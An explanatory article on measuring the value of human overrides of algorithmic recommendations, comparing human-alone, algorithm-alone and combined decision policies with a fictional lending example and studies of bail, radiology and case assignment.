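# Choosing the comparison when valuing human overrides of algorithms

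## Three ways of deciding, and what an override log records

Banks, courts and hospitals use computer programs that recommend a decision in each case but leave the final word to a person. A scoring system may recommend that a loan officer approve an application, or a risk assessment may recommend that a judge release a defendant without bail. The officer or judge overrides the algorithm by deciding otherwise. The value of these overrides is the difference between the results with them and the results of deciding the same cases another way. That value differs depending on whether the comparison is with the person working without the algorithm, the algorithm working without the person, or the same algorithm with a stricter or looser setting.

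Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, work from the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter on credit card lending whose text dates from March 2007. According to the chapter, a manager who overrides a score brings in information that the scoring system does not consider, but a high volume of overrides amounts to having no scoring threshold at all. Examiners therefore check the number and types of overrides, and whether management tracks how they perform. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook also requires banks to identify overrides of model ratings and track their performance separately. This tracking produces a default rate for the overridden loans, but a bank cannot learn from that rate alone how the same applications would have fared under another way of deciding.

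### Recommendation, decision, override

A recommendation, written *A*, is the decision that the algorithm proposes for a case under the cutoff in force. In lending, the algorithm usually produces a score, and the recommendation is to approve applicants who score at or above a cutoff chosen by the lender and to decline those below it. The FDIC chapter describes adjusting the cutoff to hold losses at a target as one of the most common responses to a model whose performance has begun to worsen. The same applicant with the same score can therefore be recommended for approval in March and for denial in June, and a lender that stores the score without that day's cutoff cannot recover *A*. Some lenders also have staff review by hand every application whose score falls within a set band. Such an application may have no recommendation to override.

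Kentucky's bail system shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, describes research on the system by the economist Alex Albright. Judges already received each defendant's risk category (low, moderate or high) when the state legislature passed a law in June 2011 recommending no money bail for the low and moderate categories. For defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, lenient decisions rose by 50 percent, although the prediction was the same as before. Setting money bail for a low-risk defendant became an override only after the law, because earlier there was no recommendation to override. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges had nothing to override in those cases in either period.

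The final decision, *D*, is what the person does with the case. An override is a final decision that differs from a recommendation the person has seen. In an override to decline, the person turns down an applicant whom the algorithm would approve. In an override to approve, the person approves an applicant whom the algorithm would decline. According to the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, credit professionals call the first a high-side override and the second a low-side override.

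A disagreement with the algorithm counts as an override only if the person has seen its recommendation. A judge who never sees the recommendation will still sometimes decide differently from it. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how often this happens by giving a judge a risk assessment's bail recommendation in a random subset of first hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial, and its preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gave the counts. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 284 of 943 cases (30.1 percent). When the judge had seen it, the decision differed in 232 of 948 (24.5 percent). Only the 232 are overrides. An auditor who pooled the two groups would report 516, more than half of them from hearings in which the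 judge had not seen the recommendation.

### The three policies

A policy, in the sense that statisticians give the word, is a rule that settles how every case gets its decision. Three policies matter for overrides:

- Under the human-alone policy, people decide every case without seeing the algorithm's output.
- Under the algorithm-alone policy, the organisation carries out the recommendation in every case, and no human can change it.
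- Under the human-plus-algorithm policy, people see the recommendation and make the final decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the same three ways of deciding, which they call human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI. McKay reports that the two extremes get most of the scrutiny, although mixed arrangements are common in high-stakes settings such as lending, mental health care and bail.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues, points out that analysts can rerun an algorithm on cases that people decided long ago to see what it would have recommended. But once a loan officer has seen the recommendation and decided, there is no way to learn how that officer would have decided the same application without it. Records from a human-plus-algorithm policy therefore let analysts recover the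 algorithm's choice in every case, but not the choice a person would have made alone. To learn about the human-alone policy, an organisation has to have people decide some cases without the algorithm.

### What the log leaves out

The third symbol is *Y(d)*, the potential outcome: what would happen in a given case under decision *d*, whether or not anyone took that decision. Every loan application has two potential outcomes, *Y*(approve) and *Y*(decline). The framework is an old one in statistics, and Ben-Michael and colleagues trace it to work by Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974. It is convenient to measure the outcome in money, so that *Y*(approve) is a gain if the applicant repays and a loss if the applicant defaults, while *Y*(decline) is zero. (Papers on the subject often code the decisions as 0 and 1, with 0 for the lenient one, and record the outcome as 1 when something bad happens.)

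An override log is an organisation's record of recommendations and what people did with them. At minimum, it has one line per case with *A*, *D* and the outcome of the person's decision, *Y(D)*. Keeping even this much takes planning. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for software that advises clinicians, lets them accept, modify or reject each recommendation through structured responses. Accepting a recommendation stores it as the final action, modifying it stores the changed drug, dose, route or frequency, and rejecting it stores the alternative where possible. The design limits each response to one or two clicks, on the ground that even ten seconds of data entry would be intolerable at dozens of recommendations an hour. If a rejection is stored without the alternative, *D* is unknown. That problem does not arise in loan decisions with only two options, since rejecting one means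 choosing the other.

An override log never records the outcome of the decision not taken, however carefully it is kept. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on measurement problems in decision support, makes this point in general terms. In lending, a lender that approves a loan sees whether the applicant repays, and knows that declining would have earned nothing. A lender that declines a loan knows that it earned nothing, but never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. So the only missing outcomes are *Y*(approve) for the applicants who were declined.

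Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term that D'Amour credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Selective labels are outcomes that are recorded only for cases decided one way. In bail data, a failure to appear in court is recorded only for defendants whom a judge released. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* gives the example of foster placement, which agencies can record only for the reports they choose to investigate. D'Amour met the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company on small loans. The company could use repayment records to see who was right when its loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have declined, but it had no such records when the officers had declined a loan that the model would have approved.

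The way analysts store such data can hide which outcomes are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as the true label multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 for selected cases and 0 for the rest. Every unselected case therefore has a recorded label of 0, whatever its true label. An analyst who codes default as 1 and drops the indicator will count every declined applicant as a borrower who did not default.

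Lenders have long filled the gap with estimates. The FDIC chapter describes "reject inferencing", in which the modeller makes assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. It notes that lending to these applicants just to find out would cost too much. The assumptions are especially hard to justify for overrides. An officer who declines an applicant with a good score may have noticed something in the interview or the paperwork that the data never captured. If so, that applicant is a worse risk than others with the same score, and an estimate based on how those others repaid will be too optimistic. If the officer was wrong, the estimate won't have that bias, but the log looks the same in both cases.

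### Policy value and the estimand

The last symbol, *V*, stands for policy value: the average or total payoff over all cases if a given policy decided them. As a total it is a plain sum over the *n* cases,

*V* = *Y*₁(*d*₁) + *Y*₂(*d*₂) + … + *Y*ₙ(*d*ₙ),

where *dᵢ* is the decision that the policy produces in case *i*. Changing the policy changes the decisions, and with them which potential outcome of each case enters the sum.

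Before choosing a method, an analyst should state the estimand, which is the exact *V*, or difference between two *V*s, that the study sets out to estimate. "The value of our reviewers" is too vague. A suitable estimand is "the lender's total payoff from one month's applications if a reviewer sees every recommendation and makes every final decision, at the present cutoff," as long as the analyst also says what counts as a default and over what period. FICO scores, the most widely used US credit scores, rank people by the risk of serious delinquency within 24 months, and a lender that counts defaults over the whole life of a loan may get a different total payoff than one that uses the 24-month period.

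The estimand also determines whose gains and losses count. D'Amour notes that a default hurts the lender most directly, while refusing someone who would have repaid mainly hurts the applicant. A policy value measured in the lender's dollars includes the interest lost by refusing that applicant but not the applicant's own loss.

### An invented lender

In this fictional example, a lender receives 1,000 applications in a month. A repaid loan earns $1,000, a default loses $4,000, and a declined application earns nothing. At the current cutoff, the algorithm would approve 700 applicants and decline 300. A reviewer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision.

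Of the 700 applicants whom the algorithm would approve, the reviewer approves 600, of whom 30 default, and declines 100. Of the 300 applicants whom the algorithm would decline, the reviewer approves 50, of whom 5 default, and declines 250. That makes 150 overrides, 100 to decline and 50 to approve. Some number *k* of the 100 applicants whom the reviewer declined against the recommendation would have defaulted on a loan, but nobody observes *k*.

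The lender also has the reviewers decide another 1,000 randomly chosen applications without the algorithm. They approve 640, and 60 of those loans default.

| Recommendation *A* | Final decision *D* | Applications | Defaults | Payoff of the final decision | Payoff of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer sees *A*** | | | | | |
| Approve | Approve | 600 | 30 | 450 | 450 |
| Approve | Decline (override) | 100 | *k* if approved, unobserved | 0 | 100 − 5*k* |
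| Decline | Approve (override) | 50 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Decline | Decline | 250 | unobserved | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 475 | 550 − 5*k* |
| **Reviewer does not see *A*** | | | | | |
| Not shown | Approve | 640 | 60 | 340 | – |
| Not shown | Decline | 360 | unobserved | 0 | – |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 340 | – |

*Payoffs in thousands of dollars. All figures are fictional.*

The log contains everything needed to calculate *V*, the value of the human-plus-algorithm policy. Of the 600 loans on which reviewer and algorithm agreed, 570 earn 1 each and 30 lose 4 each, for a total of 570 − 120 = 450. The 50 loans approved by override earn 45 − 20 = 25. The 350 declined applications earn nothing, so *V* = 475.

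The human-alone value comes from the second thousand applications, where 580 loans earn 1 each and 60 lose 4 each, so *V* = 580 − 240 = 340. The lender chose these applications at random, so they resemble the first thousand on average, even in characteristics that no one records. The total of 340 therefore estimates what the reviewers would have earned on the first thousand without the algorithm. In a real study chance would affect both totals, but the example treats them as exact. The lender could also run the algorithm on this second group without showing reviewers its recommendations and count the mismatches, which would be disagreements like those of the Dane County judge who had not seen the recommendation.

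The lender did not try the algorithm-alone policy on any group of applicants, so it has to work out the policy's value from the first thousand. The 600 loans that both approved would still earn 450. The algorithm would refuse all 300 applicants below the cutoff, including the 50 whose loans earned 25 under the reviewer, so this group would earn 0. Nobody knows how many of the 250 applicants whom both refused would have repaid, but that does not affect the sum, since the algorithm would refuse them too. The remaining 100 are applicants whom the reviewer declined and the algorithm would approve. Of these, 100 − *k* would repay and earn 1 each, and *k* would default and lose 4 each, for a total of 100 − 5*k*. The algorithm-alone policy is therefore worth *V* = 550 − 5*k*.

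The first of those pieces assumes that the 600 borrowers would behave the same way whether a reviewer or a program approved them. Ben-Michael and colleagues make a similar assumption in the bail trial, that the recommendation affects a defendant's conduct only through the judge's decision. They note that this would fail if a judge told the defendant about the recommendation and the defendant behaved differently as a result. The lender's assumption could fail if reviewers phone applicants and talk them into a smaller loan. The sum also assumes that one application does not affect another, as it might if the lender had a fixed amount to lend.

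Under those conditions, two of the three values are known. The third, the value of the algorithm-alone policy, depends on how many of the 100 people who never received loans would have defaulted. Each additional defaulter lowers that value by 5, so how the policy compares with the other two also depends on this unknown number.

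## Which comparison answers which decision

The lender in the example now has three policy values, in thousands of dollars a month: 475 for the human-plus-algorithm policy, 340 for the human-alone policy and 550 − 5*k* for the algorithm-alone policy. Which two it should compare depends on the decision it faces. It should take the value of the policy that will run if it says yes and subtract the value of the policy that will run if it says no.

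Suppose the lender's staff have always decided alone, and the lender is considering giving them the algorithm. They will either decide with its recommendation in view or go on as before, so the lender needs human-plus-algorithm minus human-alone. If the staff already work with the algorithm and the lender is considering whether to keep them, the alternative is to let the algorithm decide everything, so the lender needs human-plus-algorithm minus algorithm-alone. A lender that would go straight from staff deciding alone to the algorithm deciding alone needs algorithm-alone minus human-alone. The table lists the right comparison for each decision and a wrong one that is often used instead.

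| Decision | Comparison it calls for | Loan example | Wrong comparison often used instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce or keep the tool? | Human-plus-algorithm minus human-alone | 475 − 340 = +135 | Algorithm-alone minus human-alone |
| Keep the reviewer? | Human-plus-algorithm minus algorithm-alone | 475 − (550 − 5*k*) = 5*k* − 75 | Human-plus-algorithm minus human-alone |
| Replace people outright? | Algorithm-alone minus human-alone | (550 − 5*k*) − 340 = 210 − 5*k* | Algorithm-alone minus the human decisions in the override log |

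*Thousands of dollars a month, before the cost of software and staff. As before,* k *is the number of defaults there would have been among the 100 applicants whom the reviewer declined against the recommendation.*

An organisation considering a tool will usually see figures comparing the algorithm's performance with people's. Those figures measure the quality of the algorithm's output, but staff may ignore good output or follow it in the wrong cases. In a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model outperformed 78 percent of them on a standard measure of how well readers rank patients by likelihood of disease. Yet radiologists who received the model's output were no more accurate on average, according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributed this to radiologists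 giving the output too little weight. A hospital that bought the model because of the 78 percent figure would have seen no improvement in average accuracy.

The case for keeping human reviewers depends on how their decisions compare with those the algorithm would make alone. Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the algorithm measures the value of the algorithm instead. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) compared bail judges' decisions with the algorithm's and found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Comparing the judges with others who had no algorithm could not have shown this.

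An override log records how people perform after seeing the algorithm's recommendation, not how they would perform without it. If the lender used its log to decide whether to replace people outright, it would subtract 475 instead of 340 from the algorithm-alone value and get 75 − 5*k*. At *k* = 20 that is a loss of 25, when the correct figure is a gain of 110.

### How the three differences fit together

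Moving from human-alone to human-plus-algorithm has the same effect on the total as moving from human-alone to algorithm-alone and then adding the reviewer:

*V*(human-plus-algorithm) − *V*(human-alone) = [*V*(human-plus-algorithm) − *V*(algorithm-alone)] + [*V*(algorithm-alone) − *V*(human-alone)]

In the loan example this is

135 = (5*k* − 75) + (210 − 5*k*).

The algorithm-alone value is added once and subtracted once on the right-hand side, so it and *k* cancel. The lender can therefore know exactly what the tool is worth without knowing what the overrides are worth or what the lender would gain by replacing people. The equation holds as long as all three values cover the same applications and count payoffs in the same way.

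If *k* = 10, the tool is worth +135, the overrides are worth −25, and replacing people is worth +160. The tool is a success, since the lender earns $135,000 a month more than it did when staff decided alone. But it would earn another $25,000 a month if it carried out every recommendation, and a report on the tool's success would not show this. If *k* = 20, the tool is still worth +135, but the overrides are worth +25 and replacing people is worth +110. The overrides break even at *k* = 15, and the value of replacing people falls to zero at *k* = 42.

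Overrides can also add value when the tool adds none. Suppose the reviewers had been better at working alone, and had approved 615 of the second thousand applications with only 28 defaults. They would have earned 587 − 112 = 475, the same as they earn with the algorithm, so the tool would be worth nothing. At *k* = 20 the overrides would still be worth +25, because the algorithm alone would earn only 450. A manager who saw only the +25 might conclude that the arrangement was working well, although the lender could drop the algorithm and lose nothing.

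The same arithmetic applies to experiments that measure all three policies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments in which participants saw an AI's prediction before making the final choice. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. The AI therefore added 14 points to what people managed alone, but giving people the final say lowered accuracy to 4 points below the AI's own. When the task was to classify images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI 90 percent, a gain of 9 points over people alone and 17 over the AI alone. An experimenter who had measured only the gain over people alone would have rated the AI a better aid for hotel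 reviews than for birds. Only the comparison with the AI alone shows that people's final say lowered accuracy on the reviews and raised it substantially on the birds.

### The stricter benchmark, and what experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each combination of people and AI with several baselines. Their meta-analysis includes 370 effects, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

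Combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Their average advantage over the AI alone was *g* = 0.30, but the interval, −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero.

A fourth benchmark, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human-AI synergy, is whether the combination does better than both the human alone and the algorithm alone. It is stricter than the others because the combination has to beat both. Its lead over the better of the two is the smaller of its two separate leads, which for the lender is the smaller of 135 and 5*k* − 75. At *k* = 10, the algorithm alone is the better of the two, at 500, and the combination falls short by 25. At *k* = 20, the combination leads by 25. Above *k* = 42, the staff alone are the better of the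 two, and the combination's lead stays at 135.

This benchmark suits an organisation that can adopt any of the three policies and wants to know whether the combination is the best. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people have it in mind when they talk about the potential of human-AI systems, since if the combination did not beat both the human and the AI alone, they would simply use the better of the two. The benchmark can mislead an organisation with only two options. At *k* = 10 the combination fails it, but if the lender must keep a reviewer, that is no reason to withdraw the tool, since the staff earn 135 more with it than without it.

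Combinations beat people alone on average, and beat AI alone in the raw average, yet lost to the better of the two. This is possible because which one is better varies between experiments. In the 121 effects where people outperformed the AI, combinations beat the AI by *g* = 2.20 but beat people by only 0.46. In the 249 effects where the AI outperformed people, combinations trailed the AI by 0.53. Pooling the two groups lets the large gains over weak AI systems offset the losses to strong ones. Comparing combinations with the better of the two in each experiment removes those large gains.

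In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To explain the pattern, they suggest that people who are better than the AI overall may also be better at judging when to trust it, while people who are worse may override it in the wrong cases. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis. Results also varied widely between experiments, many of which used tasks and participants quite unlike those in a loan office, so −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for a particular lender.

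Later reviews point the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effects. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out experiments with outlying results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The run excluded simple predictive models, so it has less bearing on a loan score than the 2024 meta-analysis, which drew mostly on older kinds of AI.

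*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a similar result in health care, from a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

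Of the 1,955 effects in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 come from experiments that also measured how the AI performed alone. The other 91 percent can help someone decide whether to give people a generative AI tool, but not whether those people should still make the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the 171 may also differ systematically from the rest.

### Why the log cannot supply the human-alone value

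To value the tool, the lender needs to know what its staff would have earned without it. Most organisations have nothing like the second thousand applications in the example. The final decision *D* in the override log is easier to get, and it would be a fair substitute if people decided the same way whether or not they saw the recommendation.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this with Kentucky's bail law of June 2011. Judges received risk categories based on a score of 0 to 24 points, and the law recommended no money bail for everyone who scored below 14. Albright used high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, as a comparison group. Relative to them, decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 percent.

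That is the rise of about 50 percent that McKay reports, but the recommendation did not cause all of it. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had been using it in about 80 percent of cases, so in the rest the law introduced the prediction and the recommendation together. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the 14-point line with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation thus accounts for up to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 40 percent on the 16 percent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail. After also adjusting for judges who had not used the risk level before, Albright's final estimate is an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

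Information alone does not explain this, since most judges already had the risk level. Albright argues that the recommendation also reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. If a judge follows the recommendation and releases a defendant who then commits a crime, part of the blame shifts to the legislature. Results for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors support this argument. Judges could see without help that these defendants were low-risk, yet decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

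The lender therefore cannot rely on the common defence that experienced staff would have made the same decisions without the algorithm. Staff who learn nothing from a recommendation may still follow it because it protects them from blame. The logged decisions then lean towards the algorithm by an amount that cannot be measured from the log alone. The size of the lean in Kentucky need not carry over to lending, or even to other courts. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation only 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

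Records from before the tool arrived are a better source for the human-alone value, but other things may have changed at the same time. Kentucky's law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of defendants who came before judges after June 2011. Albright therefore dropped every offence that the provision covered. A lender that changed its advertising or interest rates in the month it installed the algorithm would have the same problem.

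Albright's results also mean that there is more than one human-plus-algorithm policy. Some organisations show staff only a prediction, such as a score or a risk level, while others add a recommendation. A lender that already shows its officers a credit score and is thinking of adding "approve" or "decline" should compare officers who see both with officers who see only the score. A comparison with officers who see neither would also include the effect of the score, whether positive or negative.

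### An experiment on replacing managers

Peru's environmental enforcement agency assigns cases against regulated firms to legal analysts, who must finish them before a statutory deadline. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a field experiment in which the agency randomly chose which analysts would get their cases from an algorithm and which from their managers. The study covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. The algorithm used each case's complexity and deadline, the expected time for each stage and each analyst's capacity.

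The agency ran the algorithm for all 95 analysts, then erased the lists for 39 of them and had managers distribute those cases as they saw fit. The other 56 analysts received the algorithm's lists. The managers never saw the erased lists and could not change the others, so this compares the algorithm alone with something close to humans alone. The managers did have some help from the algorithm, because the agency showed its suggested completion dates on about a third of their cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León adjust their estimates for these dates.

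Analysts finished 44.1 percent of the cases assigned by managers by the end of the year, and 37.8 percent of those assigned by the algorithm. (The paper's text lists the managers' rate as about 40 percent, but according to its tables that is the average over both groups.) After adjusting for the type of case and analyst, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The evidence is only suggestive, because the estimate without those adjustments is 4.3 points and not statistically significant, and a test that randomly reshuffles the assignment of analysts gives a *p*-value of 0.07.

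The likely reason is that managers had information about their staff that the algorithm lacked. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. The algorithm's shortfall was also concentrated in complex cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no difference in fines or appeal rates, but they could observe these only for cases that had reached those stages.

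An agency deciding whether to replace its managers outright could use this result, with some caution. Managers in the experiment had fewer analysts to look after than usual, and may have assigned cases more carefully than they would have across the whole office. An agency that would show managers the algorithm's lists and let them make changes needs a different experiment, and Ferreira and Cermeño León say that such a design may yield different outcomes. The 5-point loss is one of the three differences in the equation, and it doesn't determine the other two, which are the value of the lists as a tool and the value of the managers' changes to them. The bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues estimates all three differences from one trial.

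### When the law rules out one of the policies

Unlike the Peruvian agency, which was free to let an algorithm assign its cases, a lender in the European Union may not be free to let one decide on loans. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing their output. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The requirement was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to credit scoring and the second to AI that forms part of regulated products.

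From December 2027, the algorithm-alone policy would therefore be unavailable to such a lender, which raises the question of whether a comparison with it is still meaningful.

One view is that the lender should ignore the figure for a policy it cannot adopt, because it is choosing only among policies it can. Albright makes a related point about research that compares algorithms without human discretion to humans without an algorithm. This is often not the comparison that matters for policy, since people usually make the final decision even when there is an algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept that the gain over people alone can be the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. On this view, the lender should ask whether the tool is worth having, and then compare different ways of letting reviewers use it.

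The other answer is that comparing the reviewer with the algorithm alone is useful even if nobody may act on the result directly. If *k* = 10, the reviewer's overrides lose $25,000 a month. The lender cannot remove the reviewer's power to override, but it can retrain reviewers, ask for written reasons or give them more time on difficult files. It would have no reason to do any of this if it looked only at the +135. Legislators can change the rule, and they would want to know what it costs or saves. The comparison also doesn't require anyone to break the law. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their method for settings where a person must make the final decision, and it gives bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow, for how an algorithm-alone policy would have performed.

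The second answer is stronger for anyone who wants to know what overrides are worth rather than which policy to adopt. Article 14 gives people the power to override but does not oblige them to use it. A lender whose reviewers almost never override can come close to the algorithm-alone result while still having a person who can step in, so 550 − 5*k* remains a useful reference point for the lawful choices. The value of the override option is a separate quantity, which is what that lender gains or loses by having the power available at all.

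The law can also rule out the human-alone policy. Once Kentucky required judges to consider the risk level, they could no longer legally decide without it. Most people would still think it worth asking whether the risk assessment improved bail decisions.

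## Why the algorithm-alone comparison depends on the overridden cases

In the loan example, the human-plus-algorithm policy is worth (5*k* − 75) thousand dollars a month more than the algorithm-alone policy. The 850 applications on which the reviewer and the algorithm agreed don't affect this difference, because both policies make the same decision on them. The same is true of agreed cases in any comparison between these two policies, so the value of keeping a reviewer depends entirely on the cases the reviewer overrode.

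### How the agreed cases cancel

Under the human-plus-algorithm policy, case *i* pays *Yᵢ*(*Dᵢ*), the outcome of the person's decision. Under the algorithm-alone policy it pays *Yᵢ*(*Aᵢ*), the outcome of the recommendation. If *V* is the average payoff over *n* cases, the difference between the policies is

*V*(human-plus-algorithm) − *V*(algorithm-alone) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all cases of [*Yᵢ*(*Dᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*(*Aᵢ*)].

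Where the person followed the recommendation, *Dᵢ* and *Aᵢ* are the same decision, and the bracket subtracts a number from itself. The result is zero even if nobody knows the number. Only the overridden cases remain. If there are *m* of them, their sum is *m* times their average, which gives

*V*(human-plus-algorithm) − *V*(algorithm-alone) = (*m*/*n*) × the average of *Y*(*D*) − *Y*(*A*) over the overridden cases.

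The difference is therefore the share of cases overridden times the average payoff difference in those cases. The lender's reviewer overrode 150 of 1,000 recommendations, or 15 percent. At *k* = 20, the overrides gain $25,000, or about $167 each. Multiplying that average by 15 percent gives a gain of $25 per application.

Cancelling the agreed cases also removes the uncertainty about them. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) built a method on this in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, partly for organisations considering whether to replace algorithm-assisted staff decisions with the algorithm alone. They warn against estimating a range of possible values for each policy separately and subtracting one range from the other, because this treats uncertainty about the agreed cases as if it could favour either policy, when it affects both equally.

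The loan example shows the effect if the lender counts correct decisions instead of dollars. A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or declines someone who would default. The 250 applicants whom both the reviewer and the algorithm refused now matter to each policy's score, since nobody knows how many would have defaulted. With the reviewer, between 615 and 965 of the 1,000 decisions are correct. With the algorithm alone, between 575 and 925 are. Subtracting one range from the other puts the reviewer's contribution anywhere from −310 to +390 correct decisions. But the 250 applicants are the same people under both policies, and every would-be defaulter among them adds one correct decision to each total. Once they cancel, the difference is 2*k* − 60, which runs from −60 to +140. (At *k* = 20 the reviewer makes the lender $25,000 richer with 20 fewer correct decisions, because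 a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns.)

Guerdan and colleagues tried both procedures on about 48,000 records from a synthetic version of real patient data. Physicians who had seen a risk score had decided whom to enrol in a care programme for high-risk patients, and the study compared their decisions with enrolment based on the algorithm's predictions alone. One of the measures was negative predictive value, the share of patients left out of the programme who were correctly left out. The analysis assumed a limit on how far unrecorded information could shift a patient's odds of enrolment. Subtracting separate ranges gave an interval that included zero for every group except patients aged 65 and over. When the agreed cases were cancelled, the interval excluded zero for every group except White patients under 65, and the algorithm alone did worse in the groups where it excluded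 zero. Guerdan and colleagues do not regard this as a conclusive assessment of the real programme, because the data were synthetic and the analysis was narrow.

### Three conditions

Cases where the reviewer agrees with the algorithm cancel out of the comparison only if the reviewer affects outcomes through the decision alone, one case does not affect another, and the algorithm would make the same recommendations without a reviewer.

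Suppose the lender's reviewers phone each new borrower to explain the repayment schedule, and 30 of the 600 agreed loans default, compared with 36 without the calls. Each avoided default is worth 5, so the six avoided defaults add 30 on loans the algorithm would also have approved, and the reviewers' total contribution rises from 5*k* − 75 to 5*k* − 45. An analyst who looked only at overrides would miss that $30,000 a month.

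Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical test on one patient that changes the disease status of another, as might happen with an infection. A limited loan budget can also make one case affect another. If the lender has money for only 650 loans, the algorithm-alone policy cannot fund all 700 applicants it would approve, and some of the 600 whom the reviewer also approved might lose their loans. A decision-maker can link cases too. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that the judge in their bail trial decided each case without being influenced by whether earlier cases had come with a recommendation. They kept only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

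The third condition fails if the lender set a lenient cutoff because it expected reviewers to catch the bad risks. Without reviewers, it would choose a stricter cutoff, so 5*k* − 75 would compare the reviewers with a policy the lender would not use. The condition also fails if reviewers correct errors in an application before the algorithm scores it.

It is sometimes unclear which recommendation is the algorithm's. In the city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail, pretrial officers could, with a supervisor's approval, recommend departing from the algorithm. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always towards detention. An analyst who recorded the officer's version as *A* would attribute a human judgement to the algorithm.

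### Which overrides an organisation can score

Even when all three conditions hold, the formula needs *Y*(*A*), the outcome that following the algorithm's recommendation would have produced. The log lacks this outcome in exactly the cases where people overrode the algorithm, and as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, they may have done so for reasons that a researcher cannot observe.

Whether an analyst can work out *Y*(*A*) anyway depends on the setting.

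| What the organisation learns | Examples | Overrides it can score |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, whatever anyone decides | Demand forecasts; diagnoses that a later test checks for every patient | All |
| The outcome under one decision only | Loans, bail, hiring | Overrides to that decision, such as approving, releasing or hiring |
| The outcome of the decision taken, and nothing about the alternative | Treatments, prices | None |

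Suppose a planner raises a demand forecast from 80 units to 100 and customers ask for 95. The planner was off by 5 and the algorithm by 15, and the shop can calculate both errors because demand does not depend on the forecast. But the shop must learn the true demand to do this. If the planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 80, and the shop stocks 80 and sells out, nobody knows how many more customers would have bought. Similarly, a later test can show whether the doctor or the algorithm was right about a diagnosis if every patient is tested. If doctors test only the patients they suspect are ill, the hospital learns the outcomes only for those patients.

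Hiring works like lending, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes, because an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. In each of these settings, the organisation can check an override only if it leads to the decision that reveals the outcome.

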